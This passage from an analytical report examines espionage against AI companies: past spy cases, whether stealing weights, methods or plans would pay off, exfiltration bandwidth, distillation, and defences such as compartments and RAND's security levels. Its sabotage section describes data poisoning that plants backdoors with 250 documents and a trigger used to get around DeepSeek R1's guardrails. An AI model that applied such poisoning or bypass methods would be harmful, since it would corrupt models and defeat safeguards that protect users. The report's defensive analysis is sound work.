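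In *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft Cases in the US*, Mulvenon disputes the methods of an earlier version of Kim's study and argues that nationality matters, not ethnicity. But Fang and Li found that Chinese Americans faced more trade secret charges on average than other American defendants, but were not convicted on significantly more. Lewis (2021), a law professor commenting on Kim's findings, points out that we can't infer from the make-up of the defendants who committed the thefts that nobody detected or prosecuted. Investigators who look mainly at one group will mainly find offenders in that group.

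Political pressure can also increase the number of charges even if the amount of spying stays the same. Yang (2026) told a House committee that in 2020 a senior Justice Department official had directed all 94 US Attorneys' districts to bring cases involving Chinese espionage. Kim found that the department issued press releases about 80% of defendants with Asian names but only 51% of those with Western names, so anyone who relies on those announcements will get a skewed picture of the cases.

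These two studies leave out the cases against Chen and Xi, two of the best-known failed prosecutions, because both were charged under other laws.

Mistaken accusations can inflate the public count of operations by at most the number of people accused, while undetected operations could outnumber the known ones many times over. The true total may therefore be much higher than the public count, even if many accusations are wrong. That possibility is not evidence that any particular suspect is guilty, and a company that treats it as evidence against its own staff will make the same mistake prosecutors made with Chen.

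### What a single case can establish

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a method can work, even if its success rate is unknown. The NSA took apart the bugged typewriters from Moscow and showed that an implant can record what people type. But such a case only shows that the method worked against a particular target with the defences it had at the time. A similar device might fail in a building where guards X-ray new equipment.

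Cases also show roughly what sources are paid. Of the 50 Americans in PERSEREC's most recent group whose payments are known, 34 received nothing, often because the authorities caught them first. Nine of the other 16 received between $10,000 and $99,999, and nobody received $1 million. These sums exclude officers' salaries, travel and approaches to people who refused, so a successful recruitment could cost many times what the source received. For example, Xu's colleagues paid David Zheng only $3,500, but they had been inviting foreign experts to China for years.

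How long an operation went undetected is often the most useful detail for a defender. The typewriter implants went unnoticed for almost eight years, and Google took 19 months to find Linwei Ding's first uploads. Each figure shows how long a specific set of checks failed, even if the typical operation is much shorter or longer. It is often less clear why the checks eventually worked. Herbig notes that the authorities usually withhold how they caught a spy and may even doctor the public account.

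The absence of known cases is informative only if a method would leave evidence that outsiders could find. A spy chip would, so the lack of a single altered Supermicro board counts against the claim that spies planted chips in the company's servers. Conversations leave no physical evidence, so the lack of convictions for drawing secrets out of AI researchers at conferences or over dinner is almost no evidence that it doesn't happen.

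## What such operations could take from an AI company

Nobody knows how often intelligence services succeed, so an AI company can't estimate its losses from past cases. It can still work out what would have to be true for an operation to pay off. The argument that a state could gain from using human sources or close access against such a company has five premises:

1. A state gives the company enough priority to spend money and take risks on it.
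2. Its intelligence service can reach a person or place with access to what it wants.
3. The channel, meaning the route by which the stolen material leaves, can carry that material.
4. The operation finishes before the company detects it.
5. Whoever receives the material can use it before it goes out of date.

All five premises have to hold for the operation to succeed. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the operation would have about a 33% chance of succeeding. But a state can try again with another source. Which premise is weakest depends on what the state wants to take.

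### Would a state make the effort?

States clearly want what AI companies have. In September 2026 America's NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of copying the abilities of American models on an industrial scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The accusation is evidence of demand rather than of spying, because the companies allegedly did the copying by asking the models questions, and the government could have been aware of it without ordering it.

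The claim that Chinese intelligence is already collecting inside AI companies is less well supported. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy think tank, told a House committee in April that state-backed operatives wanted both trade secrets and model weights (*China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood, 2026). His main example was Linwei Ding, and he said an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers had led Ding to steal from Google. The public record of that case mentions no such officer, and four months after Mahmood's testimony the judge threw out the espionage convictions.

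A state could target an AI company without making it a top priority. RAND estimates that a leading cyber power can run more than 100 ordinary state operations (OC4) a year. China's government has aimed since 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and it would probably direct a few of those operations at the companies it wants to overtake. It is not publicly known whether any state gives an AI company the top priority of OC5.

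### Could it reach the right person?

Mahmood points out that about 38% of the top AI researchers at American companies and research institutions earned their first degree in China. He argues that China's intelligence law leaves them little choice but to help if asked. But the figure, from 2022, doesn't measure how many of them a service has approached or could threaten. Many of these researchers also have a lot to lose if they are caught spying. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang says that higher pay, talented colleagues and access to far more computing power draw Chinese researchers to the United States.

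The number of people with access matters more than where they studied. Suppose one employee in 500 would help a foreign service if it approached them in the right way. If only ten people can copy the weights, the chance that at least one of them would help is about 2%. If 1,000 people know something useful about the company's training methods, the chance rises to about 86%. The service still has to find that person, but it can look in many more places, including conferences and dinners with former colleagues.

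### What fits through the channel

The time a theft takes is the size of the material in bits divided by the speed of the channel in bits per second. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. That size is realistic, since *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) lists Ergo, an Amazon model that anyone can download, at 1.1 trillion parameters. At 1 kilobit (1,000 bits) per second, sending 16 trillion bits takes 16 billion seconds, or about 500 years.

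| Material | Size | At 1 kilobit per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 1 gigabyte per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit encryption key | 32 bytes | A quarter of a second | Almost instant | Almost instant |
| Page of notes | 3 kilobytes | 24 seconds | Almost instant | Almost instant |
| Transcript of an hour's meeting | 54 kilobytes | 7 minutes | Under half a second | Almost instant |
| 50,000 lines of training code | 2 megabytes | 4½ hours | 16 seconds | Almost instant |
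| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 2 terabytes | 500 years | 185 days | 33 minutes |

The three middle rows assume 3,000 characters to a page, 9,000 spoken words an hour at six characters each, and 40 characters to a line of code.

A hidden transmitter that has to avoid detection might reach roughly the lowest speed, while a fast portable drive can write at the highest. An ordinary office connection of 100 megabits per second falls in between and would carry the weights in about 44 hours. A thief could also shrink the file by storing each weight in half a byte instead of two, which makes a model somewhat worse but cuts every time in the last row to a quarter. The slow channel would still need about 127 years, which is too long to be practical.

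Bugs and intercepted emanations are therefore useful for stealing insights and keys, while stealing weights requires either an insider with a drive or a path through the network. Emanations are even less suitable for stealing weights than the table suggests, because an eavesdropper can't request a file.

However, these methods can be combined. Suppose a company encrypts its weights and an intruder copies the encrypted file over the network. The file is useless without the key, but a 256-bit key is small enough to send through almost any channel, so even a device that could never transmit the weights could transmit the key.

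### Getting finished before anyone notices

A slow theft gives the company more time to catch it. A thief sending 1 megabit per second moves about 11 gigabytes a day. If the company has a 1% chance each day of noticing, the thief has a 16% chance of finishing a copy that takes 185 days before being noticed, compared with 98% for one that takes two days.

Some intruders do stay hidden long enough. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published in 2024, Sella Nevo of RAND described how Russian hackers tampered with updates from the software company SolarWinds and got into more than 200 organisations. Their access went undetected for about 14 months, long enough to copy 2 terabytes twice at 1 megabit per second. They took large amounts of data, but from many networks, and a single server that holds a company's most valuable file should be easier to watch.

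Detection also harms some operations more than others. Half a file of weights is nearly useless, so a company that interrupts the copying has probably prevented the theft. A source who explains one training method a month and is caught in the seventh month has already delivered six. A company that discovers outsiders know its plans can sometimes change them, but a rival that has learned a training method can keep using it.

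### What the Soviet Union gained from stolen bombs and chips

How long stolen material stays useful depends on how the receiver wants to use it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and Soviet scientists tested a close copy in August 1949. In 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded that Fuchs and other spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated one to two years. Soviet physicists also had their own lighter, more powerful design, which they tested in 1951, so a saving of about two years is plausible.

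The spies couldn't save more time because the Soviet Union needed more than information. It also had to find uranium and build a reactor to turn it into plutonium, and stolen documents could speed up that work only so much.

The Soviet experience with chips was different. From the 1960s it was Soviet policy to copy Western electronics, and the KGB supplied designs, samples and manufacturing equipment. According to a 1985 American intelligence report, such acquisitions helped cut the Western lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to between four and six. In *Chip War* (2022), Chris Miller describes Soviet copies of American processors as consistently about five years behind. By the time Soviet engineers could make a chip, the Americans were selling a better one. Stealing a chip also didn't provide the pure materials, precise machines and practised workers needed to make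 millions of copies.

The atomic bomb was a fixed goal. Once the Soviet Union had one, it didn't matter that the Americans had already designed something better, so every month saved was a gain. In chips, the Soviet Union was trying to catch up with a competitor that was still advancing, and copying kept the Soviets behind.

AI theft could resemble either case. Nevo said in his 2024 interview that he worries most about someone using a stolen model to do "something terrible". The stolen model would still serve that purpose if the company released a stronger one a few months later. The thief can also remove the safeguards trained into the model, and the company can't monitor use of the stolen copy. But a state that wants its companies to overtake the American ones would be more like the Soviet chipmakers. It would have to keep stealing, and would still need to learn to do the work itself.

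Neither comparison gives a number for AI. But a theft that saved 18 months would matter far more in AI than in chips, because American AI companies lead by only months.

### Why steal what you can buy?

Distillation means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies do it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. A competitor can do it by sending millions of questions to another company's model through its public interface. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Mahmood attributes over 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax.

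The NSA, CISA and FBI go further and call distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy. They say it makes training a frontier model significantly faster and cheaper, but they don't estimate the time saved, which Mahmood concedes is hard to do. These accusations come from business rivals and a rival government. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China has warned of countermeasures if Washington tries to constrain Chinese AI models.

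If a competitor can get much of a model's ability by paying for its answers, it has less reason to use a spy to steal the weights of a model already on sale. A spy is more useful for stealing what the developer doesn't sell, such as an unreleased model, the results of failed experiments or the date of the next launch. A model's answers also reveal only part of how the developer made it. The agencies accuse Chinese companies of extracting the written reasoning that some models produce before answering. This reasoning may help a competitor train a model to reason in the same way, but it doesn't show how to keep a training run stable on tens of thousands of chips.

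Distillation may also get harder. The agencies advise American companies to look for suspicious accounts and to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. If that works, stealing becomes more attractive by comparison. But Martindale points out that a competitor can also buy conversations other people have had with the model, which is much harder to stop, so the supply of answers is unlikely to run out soon.

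### Three months behind, and free

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without stealing anything. Raschka measured how far these models were behind the best closed models by checking how long ago a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Ergo, was 177.

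Copying a newly released model at 1 megabit per second would therefore take a thief about twice as long as waiting for a free model with the same score. If only the overall score mattered, even a quick theft would put the thief only about three months ahead.

Other estimates of the gap are longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. Wang says Chinese companies are six to nine months behind American ones. The gap also varies by subject. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model scored about as well as the best closed ones had six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. A state that wants a hacking tool would therefore gain more from stealing weights than one that wants a general assistant.

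All these figures compare models the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A thief who took one of these private models would get a longer head start, though nobody outside the companies can say how long.

Open weights and distillation are also linked. The three agencies say that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same family as K3.1 Pro, on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If this is true, the free alternative is only a few months behind partly because its makers copy the leaders, and it might fall further behind if they had to stop. Mahmood argues that the lag has been too consistent for independent innovation to explain. That goes too far, because companies could also follow at a steady distance by reading the same papers and learning from each release what is possible.

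### Too few chips to use the loot

Computing power is AI's closest equivalent to uranium. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at about nine to one and argues that it matters more than a lead of a few months in research.

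China can't easily close that gap with its own chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. Huawei's flagship data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) forecasts that the Huawei site will remain far behind until at least 2028.

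Stolen methods could partly make up for a shortage of chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a roughly threefold yearly gain from better methods, and at that rate a ninefold shortage of chips equals two years of progress. By a rough calculation, if a country six months behind in its methods stole all the newer ones at once, it would get about 1.7 times as much out of its chips. Its ninefold disadvantage would then shrink to a little over fivefold, which is a useful gain but not enough to catch up.

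The calculation has two weaknesses. The threefold figure covers language models from 2012 to 2023, and progress since then may have been faster or slower. National totals also don't show how many chips any one project can use. A government could put a large share of its chips into a single training run while American companies divide theirs among many, an objection that Parrack considers.

Scarce computing power also makes some thefts more attractive. A thief with too few chips to train a model can steal its weights instead, and would not need many chips to run it for a few hundred intelligence analysts or hackers rather than millions of customers. Efficient methods are also most useful to those with little computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention DeepSeek, whose models competed with leading American ones on several tests despite using an order of magnitude less computing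 power and money, partly thanks to better methods. The comparison overstates DeepSeek's savings, since its published cost of $5.6 million covered only the final training run and left out earlier research. According to the American agencies, it also left out the cost of the data that DeepSeek allegedly got through distillation.

### Know-how that stays in people's heads

Some knowledge is tacit, meaning people can use it but have trouble writing it down. The sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that tried to build a new kind of laser in the early 1970s. None succeeded using published descriptions alone, and those that got it to work had been in contact with people who had already built one. Someone who steals an AI company's documents may similarly be unable to fix a training run that fails for a reason everyone on the original team would recognise.

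This is a strong objection to stealing documents, but a much weaker one to using human sources. A recruited researcher can explain why the team abandoned one approach and answer questions when the receiver gets stuck. Xu Yanjun wanted to discuss his list of technical questions in person for much the same reason. Hiring the researcher would transfer even more knowledge, usually without breaking any law, so a state with money and chips may prefer to hire researchers rather than recruit them as spies.

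AI tools can also replace some of the missing skill. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to write, analyse and refine its own software. An engineering team with this kind of help needs fewer experienced engineers. But the tool can't provide the results of a competitor's failed experiment unless someone has given it that information.

### Weights

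Stealing a model's weights would give a state the most in a single operation, but it is also the most likely to fail. Few employees need to be able to copy the weights file for their work, the file is too large to send over slow channels, and an incomplete copy is nearly useless. Companies also watch the file closely. Mahmood quotes Anthropic's head of information security as saying in 2023 that he spent almost half his time thinking about "protecting that one file".

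Mahmood also cites a 2025 report in which insiders said they believed that states regularly steal frontier weights. The distillation campaigns are mild evidence against that belief, at least for Chinese companies. A company that had the weights could run the model itself and wouldn't need 24,000 fraudulent accounts to query it. China's government might have stolen weights and kept them from Chinese companies, but then the theft would have done little to help those companies compete.

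Open weights and distillation further reduce the value of stealing a model that is already on sale. The most worrying target is a model that the company has not released, or has restricted because of what it can do, because a thief gets something he can't buy or download. This case is more like the atomic bomb, which was a fixed goal, than the race in chips.

### Insights

Human sources are best suited to stealing insights, because many people know them, they can be passed through any channel, and the state keeps whatever it has learned even if the operation ends early. RAND's experts rated human intelligence as a highly feasible way to obtain insights, even for weak attackers, although much of what they counted was probably careless talk.

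The receiver may not be able to use a stolen training recipe. China has the engineers and some of the chips that one requires. The stolen insight also has to be one that outsiders can't work out for themselves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some methods, such as the idea of reasoning models, are visible in a finished product. Once such a model is public, competitors know what to aim for, and a spy can save them only the time it takes to work out the details. Other improvements leave no obvious trace in the model's behaviour, so a source inside the company may be the only way to learn of them.

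A long relationship with a well-placed researcher could probably save a capable competitor months of work on particular problems. It is much less likely to remove the American lead while the gap in computing power remains.

### Plans

A company's plans are the easiest thing to take. A launch date or a negotiating position can be stated in a sentence, and the recipient needs no chips to use it. A microphone in a conference room would mostly pick up plans. After finding the recorder in its offices, OpenAI said it had no indication that the accused engineer had improperly taken weights, source code or customer data (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). That is only partly reassuring, because a microphone can record plans without capturing any of those.

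Most plans lose their value quickly. A launch date is useless after the launch, and a company that learns of the leak may be able to change the date. Other plans stay useful for longer. A state could use a list of planned data centres to decide where to look for sources among builders and suppliers, and knowing which research direction a company has chosen could keep a competitor from choosing the wrong one. Theft of plans is likely to succeed, but its effects are modest unless the plans concern the company's dealings with its own government.

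### Sabotage

An intelligence service could also damage a company's work instead of copying it, for example by adding harmful data to a model's training or making a long training run fail. Sabotage needs very little bandwidth. Sending 250 poisoned documents of 4 kilobytes each, or 1 megabyte in total, would take just over two hours at 1 kilobit per second.

That number comes from an October 2025 experiment, described by Mahmood, in which as few as 250 malicious documents planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The larger models did not need more documents than the smaller ones. However, the backdoor mostly just made the models produce gibberish. Mahmood is also extrapolating when he concludes that the same would work on today's best models, since a trillion-parameter model is more than 75 times the size of the largest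 one in the experiment.

Poisoning training data doesn't always require a spy. Mahmood also describes a researcher who planted text in public code repositories in 2025. DeepSeek gathered it for training, and he could then use a hidden trigger to get around the safety guardrails of its R1 model. An insider could also get data past the company's filters, or interfere at a later stage that outsiders can't reach. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said in 2024 that it had fired an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model, but that reports of losses in the tens of millions of dollars were exaggerated. Nobody reported a link to a foreign state.

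A state that is short of chips can still carry out sabotage, because it doesn't have to build or run anything. A state that can't catch up might therefore see more point in slowing its competitor down. But the damage lasts only if it stays hidden, whereas a theft can succeed even if the company finds out the next day. A company that discovers a poisoned model can go back to an earlier version or train it again, losing weeks or months. The attacker would also risk retaliation, and if its own companies rely on distilling American models, it would be spoiling the answers they copy.

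## What protects an AI company against these methods, and at what cost

A company rarely knows which employee a foreign intelligence service has approached, so its most dependable defences limit what any one employee can take. Other measures are meant to identify a recruited employee or encourage them to come forward. These are less reliable because the company has to judge people, and they damage trust more.

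### Limiting what one person can take

Compartmentalisation means dividing knowledge and access so that each person has only what they need for their work. Suppose a company has 20 valuable training methods. An intelligence service that wants all of them needs only one source if every researcher can read about all 20, but at least ten if each researcher can read about only two. If each source has a 10% chance of getting caught each year, a single source has a 90% chance of lasting the year, but the chance that all ten last is about 35%.

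Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider compartments the main structural defence against placed agents, because they work even if the company never suspects the agent. The weak points are people whose jobs span several compartments. Software can stop an administrator in one compartment from reading another's files, but somebody still has to combine the methods into a model, and that person will know more than most.

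A company's own AI tools can also undo the separation between compartments, because an assistant that can search all the company's code may show an employee material from someone else's compartment. Prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty. To prevent such searches, a company has to give the assistant the same access limits as the person using it.

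Two-person access means that nobody can open or copy the most sensitive material alone. If one employee in 500 would help a foreign service and ten can copy the weights, requiring two people for each copy cuts the chance that the service can find enough willing helpers from about 2% to about 0.02%. This assumes that the second person checks what they approve. At Google, a colleague scanned Linwei Ding's badge for him, and someone equally willing to do a favor might approve a file transfer without looking at it.

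### Finding a source

Vetting mostly catches false identities and invented careers, and even government clearance checks have missed spies. Companies therefore also need ways to notice when an employee's situation changes.

An AI company can help protect itself by requiring staff to report close relationships, gifts and suspicious approaches. It can then help an employee before he has done anything wrong, and warn colleagues whom the same stranger may contact next. Compulsory holidays can expose an employee who is already a source. He may have to be at work to hide a regular download or explain odd records, and whoever fills in for him may notice either.

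Exit procedures matter because people often take files shortly before they leave. The company can cut off access on the day someone resigns and check what they copied over the previous year or two. A routine check when Ding resigned would have found his early uploads, which Google discovered only because it heard about his presentation in Beijing. But these procedures can't stop researchers from using what they remember, and California law voids almost all agreements that stop people from joining a competitor.

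Room sweeps limit how long a hidden device can collect. A radio scan won't find a recorder that stores sound without transmitting it, so searchers also have to look behind the furniture. If a spy leaves a recorder in place for two days at a time, a thorough weekly search has about a 29% chance of finding it each time it is placed. Over ten placements, the chance of finding it at least once rises to about 97%, but by then the spy may have nine recordings.

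### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2026 study describes five security levels for algorithmic insights, each meant to stop attackers at the same level of operational capacity. Each level includes the measures below it, and the company must also protect the weights. These are some of the measures that each level adds:

| Level | Meant to stop | People | Information | Rooms and devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
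| 1 | Amateurs | No major additions | Private AI systems for internal tests | Software that detects intruders |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Security training, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers | Sensitive research only for teams that need it | Encrypted disks, managed phones |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Screening of new staff, spot checks, monitoring for unusual behaviour | Formal compartments with lists of members | No personal devices or removable drives, clear desks |
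| 4 | Ordinary state operations | Relationship reporting, strict travel rules, compulsory holidays | Two-person access, separate encryption for each compartment | Radio-shielded and soundproofed rooms, air-gapped networks |
| 5 | Top-priority state operations | Government clearance or an equivalent, no remote work, living quarters on site | Nobody in more than one top compartment | Isolated facilities with the strongest physical protection |

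At level 3, a company has a formal insider programme of screening, monitoring and checks on departing staff. Staff will notice the restrictions, but defence contractors already work under similar ones. Level 3 is meant to stop an insider who acts without an intelligence service's support, and there is no public evidence that Ding had such support. Defending against an employee backed by a foreign intelligence service falls under level 4 or 5.

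Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that levels 4 and 5 would change how research is done. At level 4, the company reviews what staff publish and post on social media, and lets them work remotely only from approved places. Level 5 bans staff from belonging to two top compartments, which is especially awkward in AI, where researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The study calls clearances an imperfect defence against placed agents, even at level 5.

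A company probably can't reach the top levels alone. Only the government can grant an American security clearance, and building and approving an isolated facility can take years. The researchers therefore advise companies that might need these levels to start planning now. A company can also protect different assets at different levels, such as its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2.

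The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about measures that would slow research. Most on both sides accepted that the security need was real and that the drawbacks were large. They disagreed about whether protecting the secrets justified those drawbacks, which depends on the company and on how long its lead will last.

### What AI companies do now

In October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on counterintelligence training at OpenAI. According to dpa-AFX's *Presse* (2026), the company warns staff about sexual approaches, offers of money for secrets and eavesdroppers in cafés. It advises them not to wear its logo outside and to leave nothing on office whiteboards, in case a spy has recruited the cleaners. Such training is cheap and may lead staff to report more approaches, but nobody has published evidence that it stops recruitment.

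OpenAI also uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices, and separates its private meeting rooms from its public ones, according to a *Financial Times* investigation that Constantin summarises. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter. Anthropic has hired people from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. In a filing for its stock market listing, it said that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected more to try.

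Anthropic (2026) also lists security measures that it planned in October 2024, some of which were already in place. They include compartmentalising information, rewarding people for reporting insider risks through a dedicated programme, requiring several people to approve access to weights, planting fake weights to catch intruders, and regularly sweeping for surveillance devices. The list was explicitly non-binding, but The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that Anthropic now requires several employees to authorise access to core datasets.

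The Korea Daily reports that Google has used an AI system called Facade since 2018 to look for suspicious behaviour in records of what staff open, so it was already in use when Ding copied files for almost a year. Facade may have improved since then, or caught other people Google never named, but having a monitoring system is not enough.

The most detailed criticism concerns OpenAI. Five people familiar with its practices told Reuters that it kept most of its code in one repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many unrelated projects. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it. According to AsiaOne, which carried the report, staff began raising security concerns before late 2022, and some concluded that managers cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left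 in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared repository contains no weights. In August it reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. That is a large share to divert while racing competitors, which suggests that managers thought the critics were at least partly right.

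### Do the safety frameworks cover a state's insider?

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on the protections a model needs if it has particular dangerous abilities. Anthropic's framework includes a security standard, ASL-3, for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. The standard originally did not require protection against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed it to exclude all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders who work for themselves.

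Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective from July) commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to RAND's level 4 and restrict even the insiders with the most access, including the chief executive. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. For such models, it plans to log all critical development work and use AI to look for worrying behaviour by insiders. This might detect a foreign intelligence service's source, but it isn't guaranteed to.

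Google DeepMind updated its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. For misuse risks, the new version adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's level 2, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The commentary does not make clear whether these insiders include people working for a state.

OpenAI's promises are more general. Its *Preparedness Framework* says the company won't release a model with a dangerous level of ability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, refers to "adequate cybersecurity protection". Neither phrase makes clear whether OpenAI claims to stop an engineer working for a foreign intelligence service. OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to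 rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

A company that excludes a type of insider from its security standard may still work to counter that threat, as Anthropic's counterintelligence hiring shows. Outsiders can learn from the exclusion not to rely on the standard against such an insider, which is more useful to them than a vague promise.

### What the government contributes

A company can't arrest anyone or check a job applicant against a secret list of foreign intelligence officers, so in the United States it depends mainly on the FBI, which investigates foreign spying. The bureau's director, Kash Patel, has called protecting frontier AI a top counterintelligence priority. However, *The new FBI* (Sifton, 2026) reports that he assigned 20% of the bureau's staff to immigration enforcement, which would be about 7,600 of its 38,000 employees. The figure does not show how many of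 them had worked in counterintelligence.

The FBI has also dismissed agents, including three with expertise on Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that an agent's sources usually can't be handed to a successor, because they trust that particular agent. Robert Anderson, who led FBI counterintelligence from 2012 to 2014, called the bureau's situation "a disaster", according to The Bulwark. The FBI says its counterintelligence arrests rose by 35% in 2025. More arrests could reflect better work, more spying or easier cases, so the increase doesn't show that the critics are wrong. However, the critics haven't identified an AI theft that the bureau missed because of the changes.

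H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in President Trump's first term, told the House Intelligence Committee on 21 July 2026 that counterintelligence had "lagged way behind" after years of losing resources to counterterrorism. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) notes that the White House had told security agencies to help protect advanced AI but had not created a dedicated counterintelligence framework for it like the one for quantum computing.

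In December *The New York Times*, citing six people, reported that the administration had disbanded the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a joint effort by the Justice and Commerce Departments against technology theft. The strike force began in early 2023 and had brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024, according to IANS. A White House official told the newspaper that the administration had taken "a series of enforcement, counterintelligence and policy actions" to protect American technology.

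Other prosecutors can still bring such cases. The US attorney for the San Francisco area named economic espionage among his top priorities in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Silicon Valley Prosecutor Targets Foreign Corporate Spying* (2026). In November the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to guard against misuse of advanced AI, including by foreign states. It's too early to tell whether the task force will take over the strike force's work. Prosecution also comes after the theft, so a warning about a suspicious applicant may be more useful to a company than a conviction.

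### The case against heavy vetting

American AI companies could lose some of their best people if they vet heavily. Many of the top AI researchers at American institutions earned their first degree in China, and the US government normally grants security clearances only to citizens. RAND's proposal is narrower than a ban on foreigners, because it would require clearance only for access to specific insights and would accept an equivalent check. Still, the restricted projects would probably be the ones ambitious researchers most want to join.

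A company that rejects people because of where they come from may also break the law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars most employers from discriminating by national origin. It makes an exception for jobs covered by a government security programme, but a private company's own vetting doesn't qualify.

Screening also produces many false alarms, because spies are rare. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council imagined testing 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A test set to catch eight of the ten would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. Raising the threshold would cut the false alarms to about 40 but miss eight of the ten spies. A company could investigate those flagged rather than dismiss them, but 1,600 investigations would take a lot of staff and leave many employees feeling accused.

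Fear can drive people away even if nobody accuses them. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Yu Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities, conducted in 2021 and 2022 after several prosecutions of scientists had collapsed. Of those surveyed, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. The most worried people may have been the most likely to answer, and universities differ from AI companies. But if even a small share of a company's researchers left for a foreign competitor, they would take more know-how than most spies could steal.

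Compartments avoid some of these problems because they apply to everyone, wherever they were born, but they limit what colleagues can discuss. At Los Alamos, General Leslie Groves wanted scientists to know only what their own jobs required, but Robert Oppenheimer insisted that they discuss problems across the laboratory. The discussions helped them solve problems quickly, and probably helped Klaus Fuchs learn about parts of the bomb he wasn't working on. An AI company faces the same choice, and may reasonably share failed experiments widely while restricting the few methods that competitors can't work out for themselves.

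Heavy vetting may also discourage people from reporting approaches. An employee with family in China may expect to come under suspicion if he mentions a strange message. American defence contractors and universities with clearances filed about 22,000 reports of suspicious contacts in the government's latest annual count, down from about 32,000. Over the same period, incidents that officials identified as foreign attempts to get sensitive information or technology rose slightly, to about 2,900. Staff may have become afraid to report contacts, or they may have stopped reporting harmless ones.

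A company can reduce the fear by applying the same rules to everyone in the same job, and by keeping the people who receive reports separate from those who decide on promotions and dismissals. The Tesla employee who turned down $1 million and exposed Egor Kriuchkov's plot had been chosen partly because he spoke Russian. If Tesla had treated its Russian speakers as suspects, he might not have reported the offer.
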